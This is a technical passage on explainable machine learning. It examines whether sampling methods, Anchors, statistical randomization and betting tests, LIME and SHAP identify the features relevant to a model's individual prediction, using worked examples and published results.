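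The test inputs may also have been unrealistic. The researchers divided continuous features into three ranges, turned these into yes/no features and measured errors on uniformly random combinations of them. If each range has its own yes/no feature, many combinations put a measurement in two or more ranges, or in none. For the iris dataset, which has four measurements per flower, only about 2% of random combinations would then describe a possible flower.

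## What do random sampling and statistical tests guarantee?

Anyone with query access can fix some features at their values in the instance, draw the others at random, and count how often the model returns the same class. The precision of a set of features S is the probability that the class stays the same. For an instance v with class c,

Prec(S) = Pr(κ(z) = c, given that zᵢ = vᵢ for every i ∈ S)

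where z is a random input from a distribution that the user chooses.

In the majority example at (1,1,1,1), with all 16 points equally likely, the empty set has a precision of 50%, {1} has 75% and {1,2} has 100%. If the feature space is finite and every point has some chance of occurring, a set is sufficient exactly when its precision is 100%.

Any lower precision depends on the distribution. Suppose features 2 and 3 each equal 1 in 90% of inputs, independently of each other. With x1 fixed at 1, the class is 0 only if both are 0, which happens with probability 1%. The precision of {1} is then 99% instead of 75%, although the model and the instance are the same.

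### How many samples are enough?

Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of samples needed to estimate a precision. The estimate from n independent samples is off by more than ε with a probability of at most 2e^(−2nε²). For an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence, n has to be at least ln(40)/(2 × 0.05²), or about 740. For an error of at most 0.01 with the same confidence, it has to be about 18,400. The number of features doesn't appear in the formula, so these sample sizes are the same for a model with 10 features or 10,000.

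Sampling often finds no counterexample, meaning an input with a different class. If a share p of the inputs that match S are counterexamples, 1,000 samples miss all of them with probability (1 − p)^1000, which is below 5% when p is above 0.3%. Finding no counterexample in 1,000 samples therefore gives 95% confidence that the precision is at least 99.7%.

This doesn't prove that S is sufficient. With thirty free binary features, 0.3% of the matching inputs is about 3.2 million points, all of which could be exceptions. If there were only one exception, a 95% chance of finding it would take about 3.2 billion random samples, three times as many queries as checking every matching input once.

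Sampling can't prove that a feature is irrelevant either. For example, the earlier model with 21 features returns class 1 only when x1 = 1 and at least one other feature is 1. All 21 features are relevant when they all equal 1, but flipping feature 2 changes the class at only two of about 2.1 million points. Someone who flips it at 1,000 random inputs has a 99.9% chance of seeing no change.

Finding a counterexample tells us more than failing to find one. If the counterexample differs from v on only a few binary features, we can query the model on every combination of those changes. This finds at least one minimal contrastive set, and every feature in it is relevant.

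### How Anchors searches for a rule

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, built an explanation tool around precision. An anchor is a rule whose conditions all hold for the instance and whose precision is above a threshold τ. The coverage of a rule is the share of inputs that satisfy it. According to the formal statement in *MAnchors* (2025), the aim is to find the rule with the largest coverage among those whose precision is at least τ with probability at least 1 − δ. The search works from the bottom up:

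1. Start with a rule that has no conditions.
2. Extend each current rule by one condition from the instance, in every possible way.
3. Estimate the precision of each candidate by drawing random inputs that satisfy it and querying the model.
4. If any candidates reach τ with the required confidence, return the one with the largest coverage.
5. Otherwise, keep the few most precise candidates and go back to step 2.

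*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) compares this to beam search, which also extends only the best few candidates at each step.

With 100 features, drawing 740 samples for every candidate would take 74,000 queries in the first round alone. To avoid this, Anchors treats step 3 as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who has to find the best of several slot machines. Each candidate is a machine, each query is a pull, and the machine pays out if the class stays the same. An algorithm called KL-LUCB keeps a confidence interval for each candidate's precision. It next queries the weakest candidate in the current top group and the strongest one outside it, since these are the two most likely to change places. A rule with a precision of 40% therefore drops out after relatively few queries. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), an earlier version of the method, used Hoeffding's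 inequality to decide when one condition was better than the others.

In the majority example at (1,1,1,1), suppose τ is 95% and the search keeps one rule per round. In the first round, features 1, 2 and 3 tie at 75%, and feature 4 has 50%. If the search keeps feature 1, then in the second round {1,2} and {1,3} have 100% and {1,4} has 75%. Anchors returns {1,2} or {1,3}, both of which are minimal sufficient sets. In the model with 21 features, Anchors stops at feature 1 and misses the other 20. Only an exact check of the model would reliably reveal the rule's single exception.

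In *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023) give an example in which the anchor for a positive restaurant review consists of the words "great", "not", "bad" and "fine", with a precision of 97% and a coverage of 12%. They report that the standard software sets τ to 95% and looks for the shortest anchor instead of the one with the largest coverage, because computing coverage can take a lot of computation and requires a collection of texts.

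They also analyse Anchors on linear text classifiers, which add up a weight for each word. Under mild conditions on the weights, an idealised version of the search picks only words that count towards the predicted class, starting with those that contribute most. This is consistent with the logical definition, because a word that counts against the class is never relevant in a linear model. But when the model is very confident, many anchors can pass the threshold, and the software picks one at random. Two runs on the same review can therefore return different words.

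Anchors may still help people predict a model's behaviour. In a user study by Ribeiro and colleagues, people given anchors predicted the model's output on new inputs more precisely, and with less effort, than people given linear explanations or no explanation.

### A precise rule can miss every relevant feature

High precision doesn't imply relevancy. Consider a model with 11 binary features:

- If x11 = 1, the class is 0 when exactly one of the first ten features is 0, and otherwise 1.
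- If x11 = 0, the class is 0 when at least one of the first ten features is 0, and otherwise 1.

The instance where every feature is 1 has class 1. Changing any one of the first ten features changes the class, so all ten are necessary. Fixing all ten at 1 guarantees class 1 whatever the value of feature 11, so feature 11 is irrelevant.

Anchors would nevertheless return feature 11 alone. With x11 fixed at 1 and all inputs equally likely, only 10 of the 1,024 matching points have class 0, so the precision is 99%. Fixing any one of the first ten features instead gives a precision of only about 49%. The anchor leaves out all ten necessary features because few points have exactly one of them equal to 0, even though those points are the closest to the instance.

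The result also depends on how the software fills in the free features. For text, according to Lopardo and colleagues, the standard software replaces each word outside the anchor with a placeholder half of the time. It therefore estimates precision on sentences with many gaps, which may be unlike any in the model's training data. *GANchors* (2019) raises a similar objection to the images that Anchors generates, and replaces them with more realistic ones from a generative model.

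### Probabilistically sufficient sets

A set is probabilistically sufficient if its precision is at least a chosen threshold. Defining a feature as relevant if it belongs to a minimal set of this kind, as before, is problematic because adding a feature can lower the precision. For example, adding feature 3 to {1} lowers it at (1,1,0,1) in the majority example. This undermines most of the earlier methods.

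Suppose a model approves a card payment if the card and the delivery address are both domestic or both foreign. Of all payments, 80% are domestic on both counts, 10% are foreign on both, and 5% fall into each of the two mixed cases. We want to explain why the model approved a payment where both were foreign.

| Features held fixed | Precision |
|---|---|
| none | 90% |
| card | 67% |
| delivery address | 67% |
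| both | 100% |

With a threshold of 90%, the method that drops one feature at a time starts with both features. Removing either one lowers the precision to 67%, so the method stops and returns both. But this set isn't minimal, because the empty set also meets the threshold.

Neither feature belongs to a minimal set at a threshold of 90%, but both do at 95%. Under the strict definition, both features are necessary because changing either one would block the payment.

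The general-purpose algorithm from the third section also gives a wrong answer here. It looks for a set that passes the test but fails once the target feature is removed. The set of both features passes at 90% and fails without the card, so the algorithm would report the card as relevant even though no minimal set contains it. So replacing the sufficiency test with an accurate estimate of precision is not enough to make the algorithm work for probabilistic sets.

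Computing these sets exactly is also harder. An algorithm can refute strict sufficiency with one counterexample, but it has to count counterexamples to decide whether the precision is at least 90%. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) reports that Wäldchen and co-authors (2021) proved that computing the sets is NP^PP-hard for models written as a list of logical clauses. NP^PP contains the problems that an NP algorithm could solve if it could also find out in one step whether more than half of all inputs satisfy a formula. It includes all of Σ₂ᴾ, the class that contains strict relevancy.

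Finding one minimal sufficient set for a decision tree takes polynomial time, but Arenas and co-authors proved in 2022 that finding a minimal probabilistically sufficient set is NP-hard, even if all inputs are equally likely. Bassan and colleagues add that the problem stays NP-hard for neural networks and tree ensembles when the distribution comes from a fixed dataset.

Bassan and colleagues also show that the difficulty largely disappears if we average the precision over all instances instead of explaining a single one. In the payment example, this average is the probability that the model treats two random payments alike if they agree on the chosen features. It is 82% with no features, 84% with the card alone and 100% with both. They prove that adding a feature never lowers this average, so dropping features one at a time works again. If the distribution comes from a fixed dataset, this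 takes polynomial time for any model that makes predictions in polynomial time.

However, the result describes the model in general and does not explain why it approved a particular payment. With a threshold of 100%, the only minimal set of this kind is the set of useful features.

### Testing one feature of one prediction

Statistical tests offer a way to study a single feature without choosing a precision threshold. Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2019), in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, propose replacing the feature's value with random alternatives and checking whether the original output was unusual. Their Interpretability Randomization Test has four steps:

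1. Record the model's output for the instance, such as its estimated probability for class c.
2. Draw K replacement values for the feature from its conditional distribution, which describes how the feature varies among inputs that share the instance's other values.
3. Query the model with each replacement value.
4. Count the outputs that are at least as high as the original, add one, and divide by K + 1. The result is the p-value.

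A small p-value is evidence against the null hypothesis, the assumption being tested. Here, the assumption is that the original output comes from the same distribution as the outputs with replacement values. If it is true, the p-value is 5% or less at most 5% of the time, however complicated the model is. The p-value can't be lower than 1/(K + 1), so K has to be at least 19 for it to reach 5%.

Burns and colleagues test whether a feature's effect is surprising, rather than whether the model uses the feature at all. They point out that changing any input of a neural network usually changes the output at least slightly, so a null hypothesis of no effect would always be false.

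An important feature can have a high p-value. At (1,1,0,1) in the majority example, feature 1 is necessary. But if its two values are equally likely and the output is just the class, about half of the replacements leave the class at 1, so the p-value is about 50%. At (1,1,1,1), no single replacement changes the class, so the p-value is 100% for every feature, including the three relevant ones.

When the model outputs only a class, a p-value below 100% proves that the feature is necessary, because at least one replacement must have changed the class. But for a categorical feature, querying each alternative value once takes fewer queries and gives a definite answer. The test is more useful when the model outputs a probability, because it can detect features that affect the model's confidence without changing the class.

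### Testing many features

If we test 100 features at the 5% level and the null hypothesis is true for all of them, we expect about five false positives. Burns and colleagues therefore use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the reported features. The procedure sorts the N p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kα/N, and reports the first k features. This keeps the false discovery rate at or below α if the tests are independent or have certain kinds of positive dependence.

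The correction increases the number of draws needed. With 100 features, α = 20% and K = 100 draws, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 1%. For k = 1, the limit is 0.2%, so no feature can have a p-value that low. The procedure can therefore report features only if at least five pass together.

Burns and colleagues also propose a One-Shot Feature Test, which needs less computation because it draws only one replacement per feature. The test records how much the model's output falls after each replacement. Under the null hypothesis, a fall is as likely as an equally large rise, so the number of large rises is an estimate of how many large falls are due to chance. The test's guarantee holds only if the features or the test statistics are independent.

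They tested both methods on artificial data, where they knew the right answers. Each feature had a 30% chance of having an unusual value, with a mean of 4, and otherwise came from the same distribution as the replacement values. One model was a neural network trained to add up the absolute values of 25 features. The other had 100 features in 50 pairs, and a pair affected the output only if both of its values were at least 3 in absolute size. These are the results of the one-sided tests, with a target false discovery rate of 20%:

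| Model | Features | False discoveries, randomization test | Important features found | False discoveries, one-shot test | Important features found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | independent | 13.9% | 97.9% | 21.2% | 96.2% |
| Network | correlated | 12.9% | 71.6% | 14.2% | 61.1% |
| Pairs | independent | 0.2% | 39.3% | 0.6% | 83.6% |
| Pairs | correlated | 0% | 0% | 7.3% | 2.5% |

The false discovery rate stayed below the target in all but one case, where it was slightly above. The share of important features found ranged from nearly all to none. The low figure of 39.3% may be partly due to the number of draws, since K was 100 and this model had 100 features.

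The network used all 25 of its features for every prediction, but a feature counted as important only if its value was unusual. These figures therefore don't measure how well the tests find the features a model uses, let alone the relevant ones.

### Holding only some of the other features fixed

The randomization test keeps every other feature at its value in the instance, so it can't detect features 1 to 3 at (1,1,1,1), where each one can substitute for another. *SHAP-XRT* (Teneggi, Bharti and colleagues, 2022) removes this restriction. It holds a chosen set C of other features fixed and draws everything else at random. The null hypothesis is that the model's output has the same distribution whether or not feature j is also held fixed.

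When the output is the class, the null hypothesis is that C has the same precision with and without feature j. In the majority example, {2} has a precision of 75% and {1,2} has 100%, so the null hypothesis is false for feature 1 with C = {2}. The test fixes feature 1, averages L outputs, and compares the result with K averages, each also over L outputs, computed without fixing feature 1. With K = 19 and L = 20, it takes 400 queries and gives a p-value of 5% about 94% of the time.

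This test is closer to a test of relevancy. If a feature t is relevant, removing it from some sufficient set makes that set insufficient, so the set's precision falls below 100% (assuming again that the feature space is finite and every point can occur). The null hypothesis is then false for at least one choice of C. But it can also be false for an irrelevant feature. In the model with 11 features, fixing feature 11, which is irrelevant, raises the precision from about 50% to 99%.

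The user also has to know which C to try. With 20 features, there are 524,288 choices of C for each feature. The simplest correction for so many tests, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests, so each test would need more than 10 million draws.

Teneggi and colleagues instead combine all the tests for one feature into a single valid p-value by doubling a weighted average of their p-values. They use the same weights as the Shapley value and prove that a large Shapley value implies a small expected p-value. But the combined p-value can be large even when the feature matters for one set C. For feature 1 at (1,1,1,1), the p-value is 100% whenever C contains both 2 and 3, and these sets have a third of the total weight. The combined p-value is therefore at least 67%, however many samples we draw.

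### Testing by betting

In the tests so far, the user chooses the number of draws in advance. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (Teneggi and Sulam, 2024) uses tests that can stop as soon as there is enough evidence. *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019) explains the general idea. Someone who doubts a hypothesis bets against it at odds that would be fair if it were true, and the winnings measure the evidence against it.

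The tester starts with a wealth of 1. In round t, they bet a fraction v of their current wealth and receive a payoff κₜ between −1 and 1. This multiplies their wealth by 1 + vκₜ. If the null hypothesis is true, the expected payoff is zero, and the chance that their wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. At the 5% level, the tester can stop and reject the hypothesis once their wealth reaches 20.

For feature 1 with C = {2}, each round could query one random input with both features fixed and another with only feature 2 fixed. The tester wins the bet if only the first input gets class 1, loses if only the second does, and otherwise keeps the stake. In this example, the tester wins a quarter of the rounds and never loses. If the tester bets half their wealth each round, it passes 20 after eight wins. This takes 32 rounds, or 64 queries, on average, compared with 400 queries for the previous test.

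Teneggi and Sulam apply this to concepts in images, such as "has an orange bill", rather than to individual pixels. Their null hypothesis has the same form as the one in *SHAP-XRT*, with concepts in place of features. They also rank concepts by how quickly the tests reject the null. To control the false discovery rate across m concepts, they require a wealth of m/(kα) for the kth rejection. With 14 concepts and α = 5%, the threshold falls from 280 for the first rejection to 20 for the last. Unlike Benjamini–Hochberg, this procedure works under any dependence between the tests.

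On photographs of birds, with 14 concepts per image, they compared the concepts the test found important with those human annotators had marked as present. The F1 score, which is 1 when there are no false or missed detections, was 0.93 when the test held one or two other concepts fixed and 0.88 when it held four. This is indirect evidence, since a model may ignore a clearly visible concept.

### Getting the replacement values right

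All these tests need replacement values from the correct conditional distribution, which the user usually has to estimate. A poor estimate can raise the randomization test's false-positive rate, but by no more than the total variation distance between the estimated and true distributions. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same event. If it is at most 0.1, a false-positive rate of 5% can rise to at most 15%. But the distance is unknown, and it is hard to estimate when there are many features.

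Burns and colleagues found this problem when they used a generative model to fill in parts of photographs. Their one-shot test marked an arbitrary patch of sky as important to the prediction "airship". The generated replacement looked unrealistic and lowered the predicted probability from 97% to 81%.

More recent work has focused on better conditional models. *LUCID* (Wang, Katta and colleagues, 2026) uses Bayesian regression trees to estimate the conditional distribution of one feature. Its score for a single prediction is the average squared change in output when the feature is replaced, with an interval that reflects uncertainty in the estimated distribution. The paper proves that if the squared changes are bounded, the error in the score shrinks at least as fast as the error in the distribution.

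If the output is 0 or 1, the score is the probability that replacing the feature changes the class, which equals one minus the precision of all the other features. Feature 1 scores 0.5 at (1,1,0,1) in the majority example. If the score is exact rather than estimated, a value above zero means that some replacement changes the class, so the feature is necessary.

A score of zero is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues give three possible reasons: the model doesn't use the feature there, the other features determine its value, or all its plausible values give the same output. If a model uses both age and year of birth, each could score zero because the other determines it.

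They therefore also replace groups of features together. At (1,1,1,1), features 1 and 2 each score zero alone but 0.25 together, because the class changes when both become 0. With a 0/1 output, a positive group score shows that the group is contrastive and so contains at least one relevant feature.

Other recent tests study a population instead of one prediction. *Conditional Feature Importance with Generative Modeling Using Adversarial Random Forests* (2025) draws replacement feature values from a type of random forest and tests whether they worsen a model's predictions on average. *Semi-knockoffs* (2026) and *Valid Feature-Level Inference for Tabular Foundation Models via the Conditional Randomization Test* (2026) test whether a feature carries information about an outcome that the other features don't. Both control false positives with a finite number of samples.

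These tests normally use the true outcome, such as whether a borrower repaid, so a feature can pass even if the bank's model ignores it. If an auditor used the model's predictions instead, a positive result would be evidence that the feature is useful, but it wouldn't show which predictions the feature is relevant to.

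## Do LIME and SHAP scores show which features are relevant?

LIME and SHAP give each feature a score, using only query access to the model and a way to fill in the features that vary. These scores don't always show which features are relevant, because an irrelevant feature can have the highest score and a relevant one can score exactly zero. Users can therefore be misled about relevancy when they take a large score to mean that a feature mattered to the prediction and a score near zero to mean that it didn't, as they often do.

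Suppose a bank approves a loan if the applicant has a guarantor (x1 = 1) or has no debts (x2 = 0). The bank approves an applicant who has both a guarantor and debts, which is the instance (1,1). Having a guarantor is enough for approval, but having debts is not, because the bank rejects applicants who have debts and no guarantor. The only minimal sufficient set is therefore {1}, and feature 2, debts, is irrelevant.

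### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in 2016. It explains a prediction in four steps:

1. Make many altered copies of the instance by changing some of its features at random.
2. Query the model on each copy.
3. Give each copy a weight that is smaller the more the copy differs from the instance.
4. Fit a linear model to the weighted results, usually with a limit on how many features it may use.

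The coefficients of the linear model are the scores.

The loan example has only four possible inputs. Suppose LIME uses all four, counts approval as 1 and rejection as 0, and multiplies a copy's weight by w for each changed feature. An ordinary weighted fit gives the scores below. The last column shows the score of feature 1 in the majority example at (1,1,1,1), where features 2 and 3 have the same score.

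| w | Guarantor | Debts | Feature 1, majority example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1/4 | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.32 |
| 1/99 | 0.99 | −0.01 | 0.02 |

With equal weights, the scores of the relevant and irrelevant features differ only in sign. As w falls, each score approaches the effect of changing that feature alone, so LIME approximately tests whether the feature is necessary. This helps in the loan example, where the score for debts approaches zero. But it fails in the majority example, where no single change alters the class, so the scores for features 1 to 3 also approach zero even though those features are relevant.

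The user also has to choose how to alter the features, how many copies to make and how many features to keep. If the limit is two features, LIME has to drop one of the three relevant features in the majority example, although their scores are equal. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, found that for regression models the standard software stores two copies of the coefficients with opposite signs, so a program that reads the wrong copy reverses the sign of every effect.

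### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in 2017. It treats the features as players in a game. The payoff of a set S is A(S), the model's average output when the features in S have their values from the instance and the others vary. The score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] · [ A(S ∪ {i}) − A(S) ]

where m is the number of features and the sum covers every set S that doesn't contain i. The second bracket is the change in the average when feature i joins S. The first is a weight, equal to the probability that the features in S are exactly the ones that come before i in a random order.

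For the loan example, suppose that all four inputs are equally likely:

| Features held fixed | Average output |
|---|---|
| none | 3/4 |
| guarantor | 1 |
| debts | 1/2 |
| both | 1 |

With two features, each weight is 1/2. Fixing the guarantor raises the average by 1/4 if nothing else is fixed, and by 1/2 if debts are already fixed, so its score is 3/8. Fixing debts lowers the average by 1/4 if nothing else is fixed and changes nothing if the guarantor is already fixed, so the score for debts is −1/8. Debts therefore have a non-zero score despite being irrelevant, even though this calculation is exact.

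The two scores add up to 1/4, which is the difference between the prediction, 1, and the overall average, 3/4. SHAP scores always add up in this way.

KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP that works with query access, gets the same scores from a weighted regression. Each set S is one data point, with A(S) as the value to predict and one variable per feature, equal to 1 if the feature is in S and 0 otherwise. A set of s features has the weight (m − 1)/[C(m,s)·s·(m − s)], where C(m,s) is the number of sets of that size. The fit must match A(S) exactly for the empty set and the full set.

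In the loan example, the empty set fixes the starting point at 3/4, and the full set requires the scores to add up to 1/4. The sets with one feature, taken alone, would give the guarantor a score of 1/4 and debts a score of −1/4. These add up to zero instead of the required 1/4, so the closest fit adds 1/8 to each, which again gives 3/8 and −1/8.

SHAP also leaves several choices to the user, including the distribution of inputs. If 90% of applicants have debts instead of 50%, the score for debts changes from −0.125 to −0.025, although the feature's relevancy is the same.

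SHAP scores also vary with how the method treats features that depend on each other. Suppose two binary features are always equal, each is 1 half of the time, and the model returns the value of the first. At (1,1), the "marginal" version of SHAP ignores the dependence when it fills in values for features that aren't fixed, and gives the first feature 1/2 and the second 0. The "conditional" version fills in only values that fit the fixed ones, and gives each feature 1/4, although the model doesn't use the second. People often get whichever version is their software's default. Selbæk and Hammer compared the two versions for tree models on real data and found that the scores reproduced the models' predictions almost equally well, but this is only one way to judge the scores.

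In the marginal version, a feature that is not useful has an exact score of zero, because fixing it never changes the average. A non-zero exact score therefore proves that the feature is useful, and so relevant to at least one instance, though possibly not the one the user asked about.

### How often do the scores disagree with relevancy?

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, give an example of the opposite error, a relevant feature with a score of zero. Their model has three binary features. If x1 = 1, it returns the value of x2, and otherwise it returns the value of x3. At (1,1,1), the minimal sufficient sets are {1,2} and {2,3}, so all three features are relevant. This is the calculation for feature 1:

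| Other features fixed | Average without feature 1 | Average with feature 1 | Change | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 1 | +1/4 | 1/6 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 1/2 | −1/4 | 1/6 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |

Fixing feature 1 makes class 1 more likely if feature 2 is already fixed, and less likely if feature 3 is. These effects cancel, so feature 1 scores zero. Features 2 and 3 score 3/8 and 1/8.

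To find out how common such cases are, Huang and Marques-Silva searched all 65,536 functions of four binary variables, with every input equally likely. They counted the functions where each kind of mismatch occurs for at least one of the 16 instances:

| Mismatch | Functions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 65,320 | 99.67% |
| An irrelevant feature has a larger score than a relevant one, ignoring signs | 40,448 | 61.72% |
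| A relevant feature scores zero | 7,800 | 11.90% |
| A relevant feature scores zero and an irrelevant one doesn't | 2,592 | 3.96% |

These shares are higher than the risk for a single prediction, because a function counts if even one of its 16 instances is bad. The wrong ranking in the second row occurred in 105,184 of about a million instances, or 10%. Relevant features received a score of zero in at most 4% of instances. But in more than 1,500 instances, every irrelevant feature outranked every relevant one.

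Most four-variable functions do not resemble trained models, so Huang and Marques-Silva also trained decision trees on six public datasets with 6 to 10 binary features. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in 3% to 59% of instances, depending on the dataset, and the share was above half for three datasets. No relevant feature scored exactly zero.

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) proves that each kind of mismatch can also occur in functions with any number of features above two or three. The proof doesn't establish how often trained models with many features behave like these functions.

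In regression, an irrelevant feature can even get all the credit. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, describe a tree with two binary features that returns 1 whenever x1 = 1. If x1 = 0, it returns 1.5 when x2 = 1 and −0.5 when x2 = 0. At (1,1), feature 1 fixes the output at 1 and feature 2 has no effect unless x1 changes. Yet feature 1 scores 0 and feature 2 scores 1/4. (The paper treats outputs as different if they are more than 0.5 apart. Since 1 and 1.5 are exactly 0.5 apart, the example needs a slightly smaller tolerance.)

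### A different question

These scores are all calculated correctly. SHAP measures how a feature's value shifts the average output. In the loan example, debts lower that average, since half of the applicants with debts get a loan, compared with three quarters of all applicants. Debts therefore get a negative score. An applicant who might lose their guarantor would want to know that debts count against approval, but couldn't learn it from a list of minimal sufficient sets for the current decision.

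The dispute is partly about the word "influence". Huang and Marques-Silva quote an early paper on Shapley values in machine learning, according to which a feature with "no influence on the prediction" gets a contribution of zero. They take this to mean that irrelevant features should score zero. But if a feature has influence whenever it shifts one of the averages, then debts do have influence, and the SHAP scores are consistent with the paper's claim.

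On this reading, the 99.67% figure is unsurprising, because an irrelevant feature can still be useful, and fixing a useful feature usually changes some average. The wrong rankings are a more serious problem, because people use the scores to decide which features to look at first. An auditor who wants to know which features guaranteed a decision may examine the wrong ones if they follow a ranking by average effect.

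A score of zero caused by cancellation is also hard to defend as a summary of average effects. In the three-feature model, fixing feature 1 changes the average in two of the four cases. A user who sees only the zero can't tell this feature apart from one that the model ignores.

### Scores based on sufficiency

Létoffé and colleagues keep the Shapley formula but change the payoff. A set of features gets 1 if it is sufficient and 0 if it isn't, instead of the average output. In the loan example, {1} and {1,2} get 1, while {2} and the empty set get 0. Adding the guarantor makes an insufficient set sufficient whether or not debts are already fixed, so the guarantor's score is 1. Adding debts never does this, so their score is 0.

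They prove that with this payoff a feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant. Adding a feature to a sufficient set keeps it sufficient, so the payoff never falls when a feature joins, and there are no negative contributions to cancel positive ones. A feature's score is therefore positive if at least one set becomes sufficient when the feature joins. The enlarged set is a witness, which is what the general-purpose algorithm searches for. In the three-feature model, the scores become 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6, so feature 1 no longer scores zero and feature 2, the only necessary one, has the highest score.

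Unlike relevancy, these scores also rank the features. They are a version of the Shapley–Shubik index, which political scientists use to measure voting power. In the earlier vote with seven members and a quota of 21, the results are:

| Member | Votes | Share of minimal sets | Sufficiency-based score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 100% | 57.4% |
| 2 | 9 | 25% | 25.7% |
| 3 and 4 | 4 each | 75% each | 7.4% each |
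| 5, 6 and 7 | 1 each | 25% each | 0.7% each |

Unlike the share of minimal sets, the sufficiency-based score ranks the members in order of their votes.

*The Explanation Game* (2025) adopts the same payoff and attributes the flaws of the usual SHAP scores solely to the choice of payoff. But the new payoff requires a sufficiency test, so query access is no longer enough for most models. And because a score of zero means that a feature is irrelevant, computing the exact scores is at least as hard as deciding relevancy. Létoffé and colleagues prove that computing the new scores is NP-hard even for d-DNNF circuits, a restricted kind of logical circuit for which the usual SHAP scores take polynomial time. Their polynomial-time algorithm for these scores needs a table of the model's output for every possible input, which has more than a billion rows for 30 binary features.

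They also propose a change called sSHAP, which needs less computation and still works with query access. It replaces the model's output with 1 if the class matches the prediction being explained and 0 if it doesn't, then runs SHAP. The scores then no longer depend on the numbers assigned to the classes. On six small decision trees with more than two classes, SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one 43 times, while sSHAP never did.

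sSHAP is still not a test of relevancy. If a model's only classes are 0 and 1 and the prediction is 1, the replacement changes nothing, so the score for debts is still −1/8 and the relevant feature in the three-feature model still scores zero.

### Estimating the scores

With m features, the exact SHAP formula adds up 2^(m−1) terms for each feature. That is more than 500 million terms per feature when m is 30, so SHAP tools often estimate the scores from a sample.

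One way to estimate SHAP scores is to draw random orders of the features and record how the output changes as each feature in turn is set to its value in the instance. If outputs lie between 0 and 1, each change lies between −1 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 2,950 orders are then enough to estimate one feature's score to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, whatever the number of features. With m features, each order takes m + 1 queries and gives one measurement for every feature, so 2,950 orders of 20 features take about 62,000 queries.

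KernelSHAP instead samples sets of features for its regression, choosing very small and very large sets most often. With 20 features, it is about five times as likely to choose a set of size 1 as a set of size 10. Musco and Witter's Leverage SHAP samples sets by their leverage scores, which measure how strongly a data point can affect a regression. With m features, a set of size s has a leverage score of 1/C(m,s), so every size is equally likely.

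Musco and Witter prove that, for a fixed accuracy and confidence, this method needs to evaluate only on the order of m log m sets. Their error bound scales with how far the payoffs are from being additive. If each feature changes the average by the same amount whatever else is fixed, the regression fits perfectly and the error is zero. The bound is weaker when features interact strongly. A 2025 successor by Witter, Liu and Musco fits the sampled payoffs with a more flexible model whose Shapley values are quick to compute. It then uses further sampling to correct that model's errors.

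These guarantees matter because a poor estimate can itself be misleading. Huang and Marques-Silva compared the SHAP software's scores with the exact scores on the six datasets with binary features. The software ranked the features correctly for only 3.5% of the 3,200 instances. For more than 70% of the instances, it put over four pairs of features in the wrong order.

But a better estimator only gets closer to the exact SHAP score, which for debts is −1/8. Accurate sampling would not make the sufficiency-based scores a practical test of relevancy either, because a relevant feature's score can be extremely small. In the earlier example of a 31-feature majority vote, the added 32nd feature matters only for one set of 16 voting features. It is relevant, but its sufficiency-based score is 1/(32 × 300,540,195), or about one in 9.6 billion, which no realistic number of samples could distinguish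 from zero.

### When guessing would do as well

Users also rely on scores to predict the effect of changing a feature. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took near-zero Shapley values as evidence that certain eligibility rules had no effect on patients' survival.

A SHAP score of zero doesn't show whether a feature affects a model's output, or in which direction. For example, suppose a model has one feature, x, which is equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1, and the instance is x = 0. The SHAP score is the output at 0 minus the average output. For a model that returns x, both are zero, so the score is zero. The score is also zero for a model that returns −x and for one that always returns 0. But raising x increases the first model's output, decreases the second's and doesn't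 affect the third's.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove a general version of this for methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a chosen baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of functions of one feature each, a feature's score depends only on that feature's function. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks.

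The theorem has two main assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its value in the instance, and some of the baseline lies outside the range of changes that the user is asking about.
- The possible models include ones that behave in either of the two ways the user wants to distinguish within that range, and follow simple piecewise linear functions outside it. Moderately large neural networks meet this condition, but linear models do not.

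Suppose a user relies only on the scores to decide whether raising a feature slightly would increase or decrease the output. The theorem states that, in the worst case, the user's probabilities of being right about a model of the first kind and about a model of the second kind add up to at most 100%, which is no better than tossing a coin.

The proof follows the one-feature example. Whatever a model does near the instance, someone can change its outputs elsewhere so that the average gives any chosen score. Two models with opposite behaviour near the instance can therefore have identical scores.

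Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at average performance, since a worst case might not be typical of real models. For one simple family of polynomials, they proved that the sign of the score is wrong for between 25% and 50% of models. They also trained neural networks on eight standard datasets to test whether the methods could identify if raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether they could find features where a small change had an unusually large effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at both tasks. LIME and other local methods could do better on simple tables of data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

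*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that separate scores for each feature cannot represent even some very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. It proposes scoring groups of features instead.

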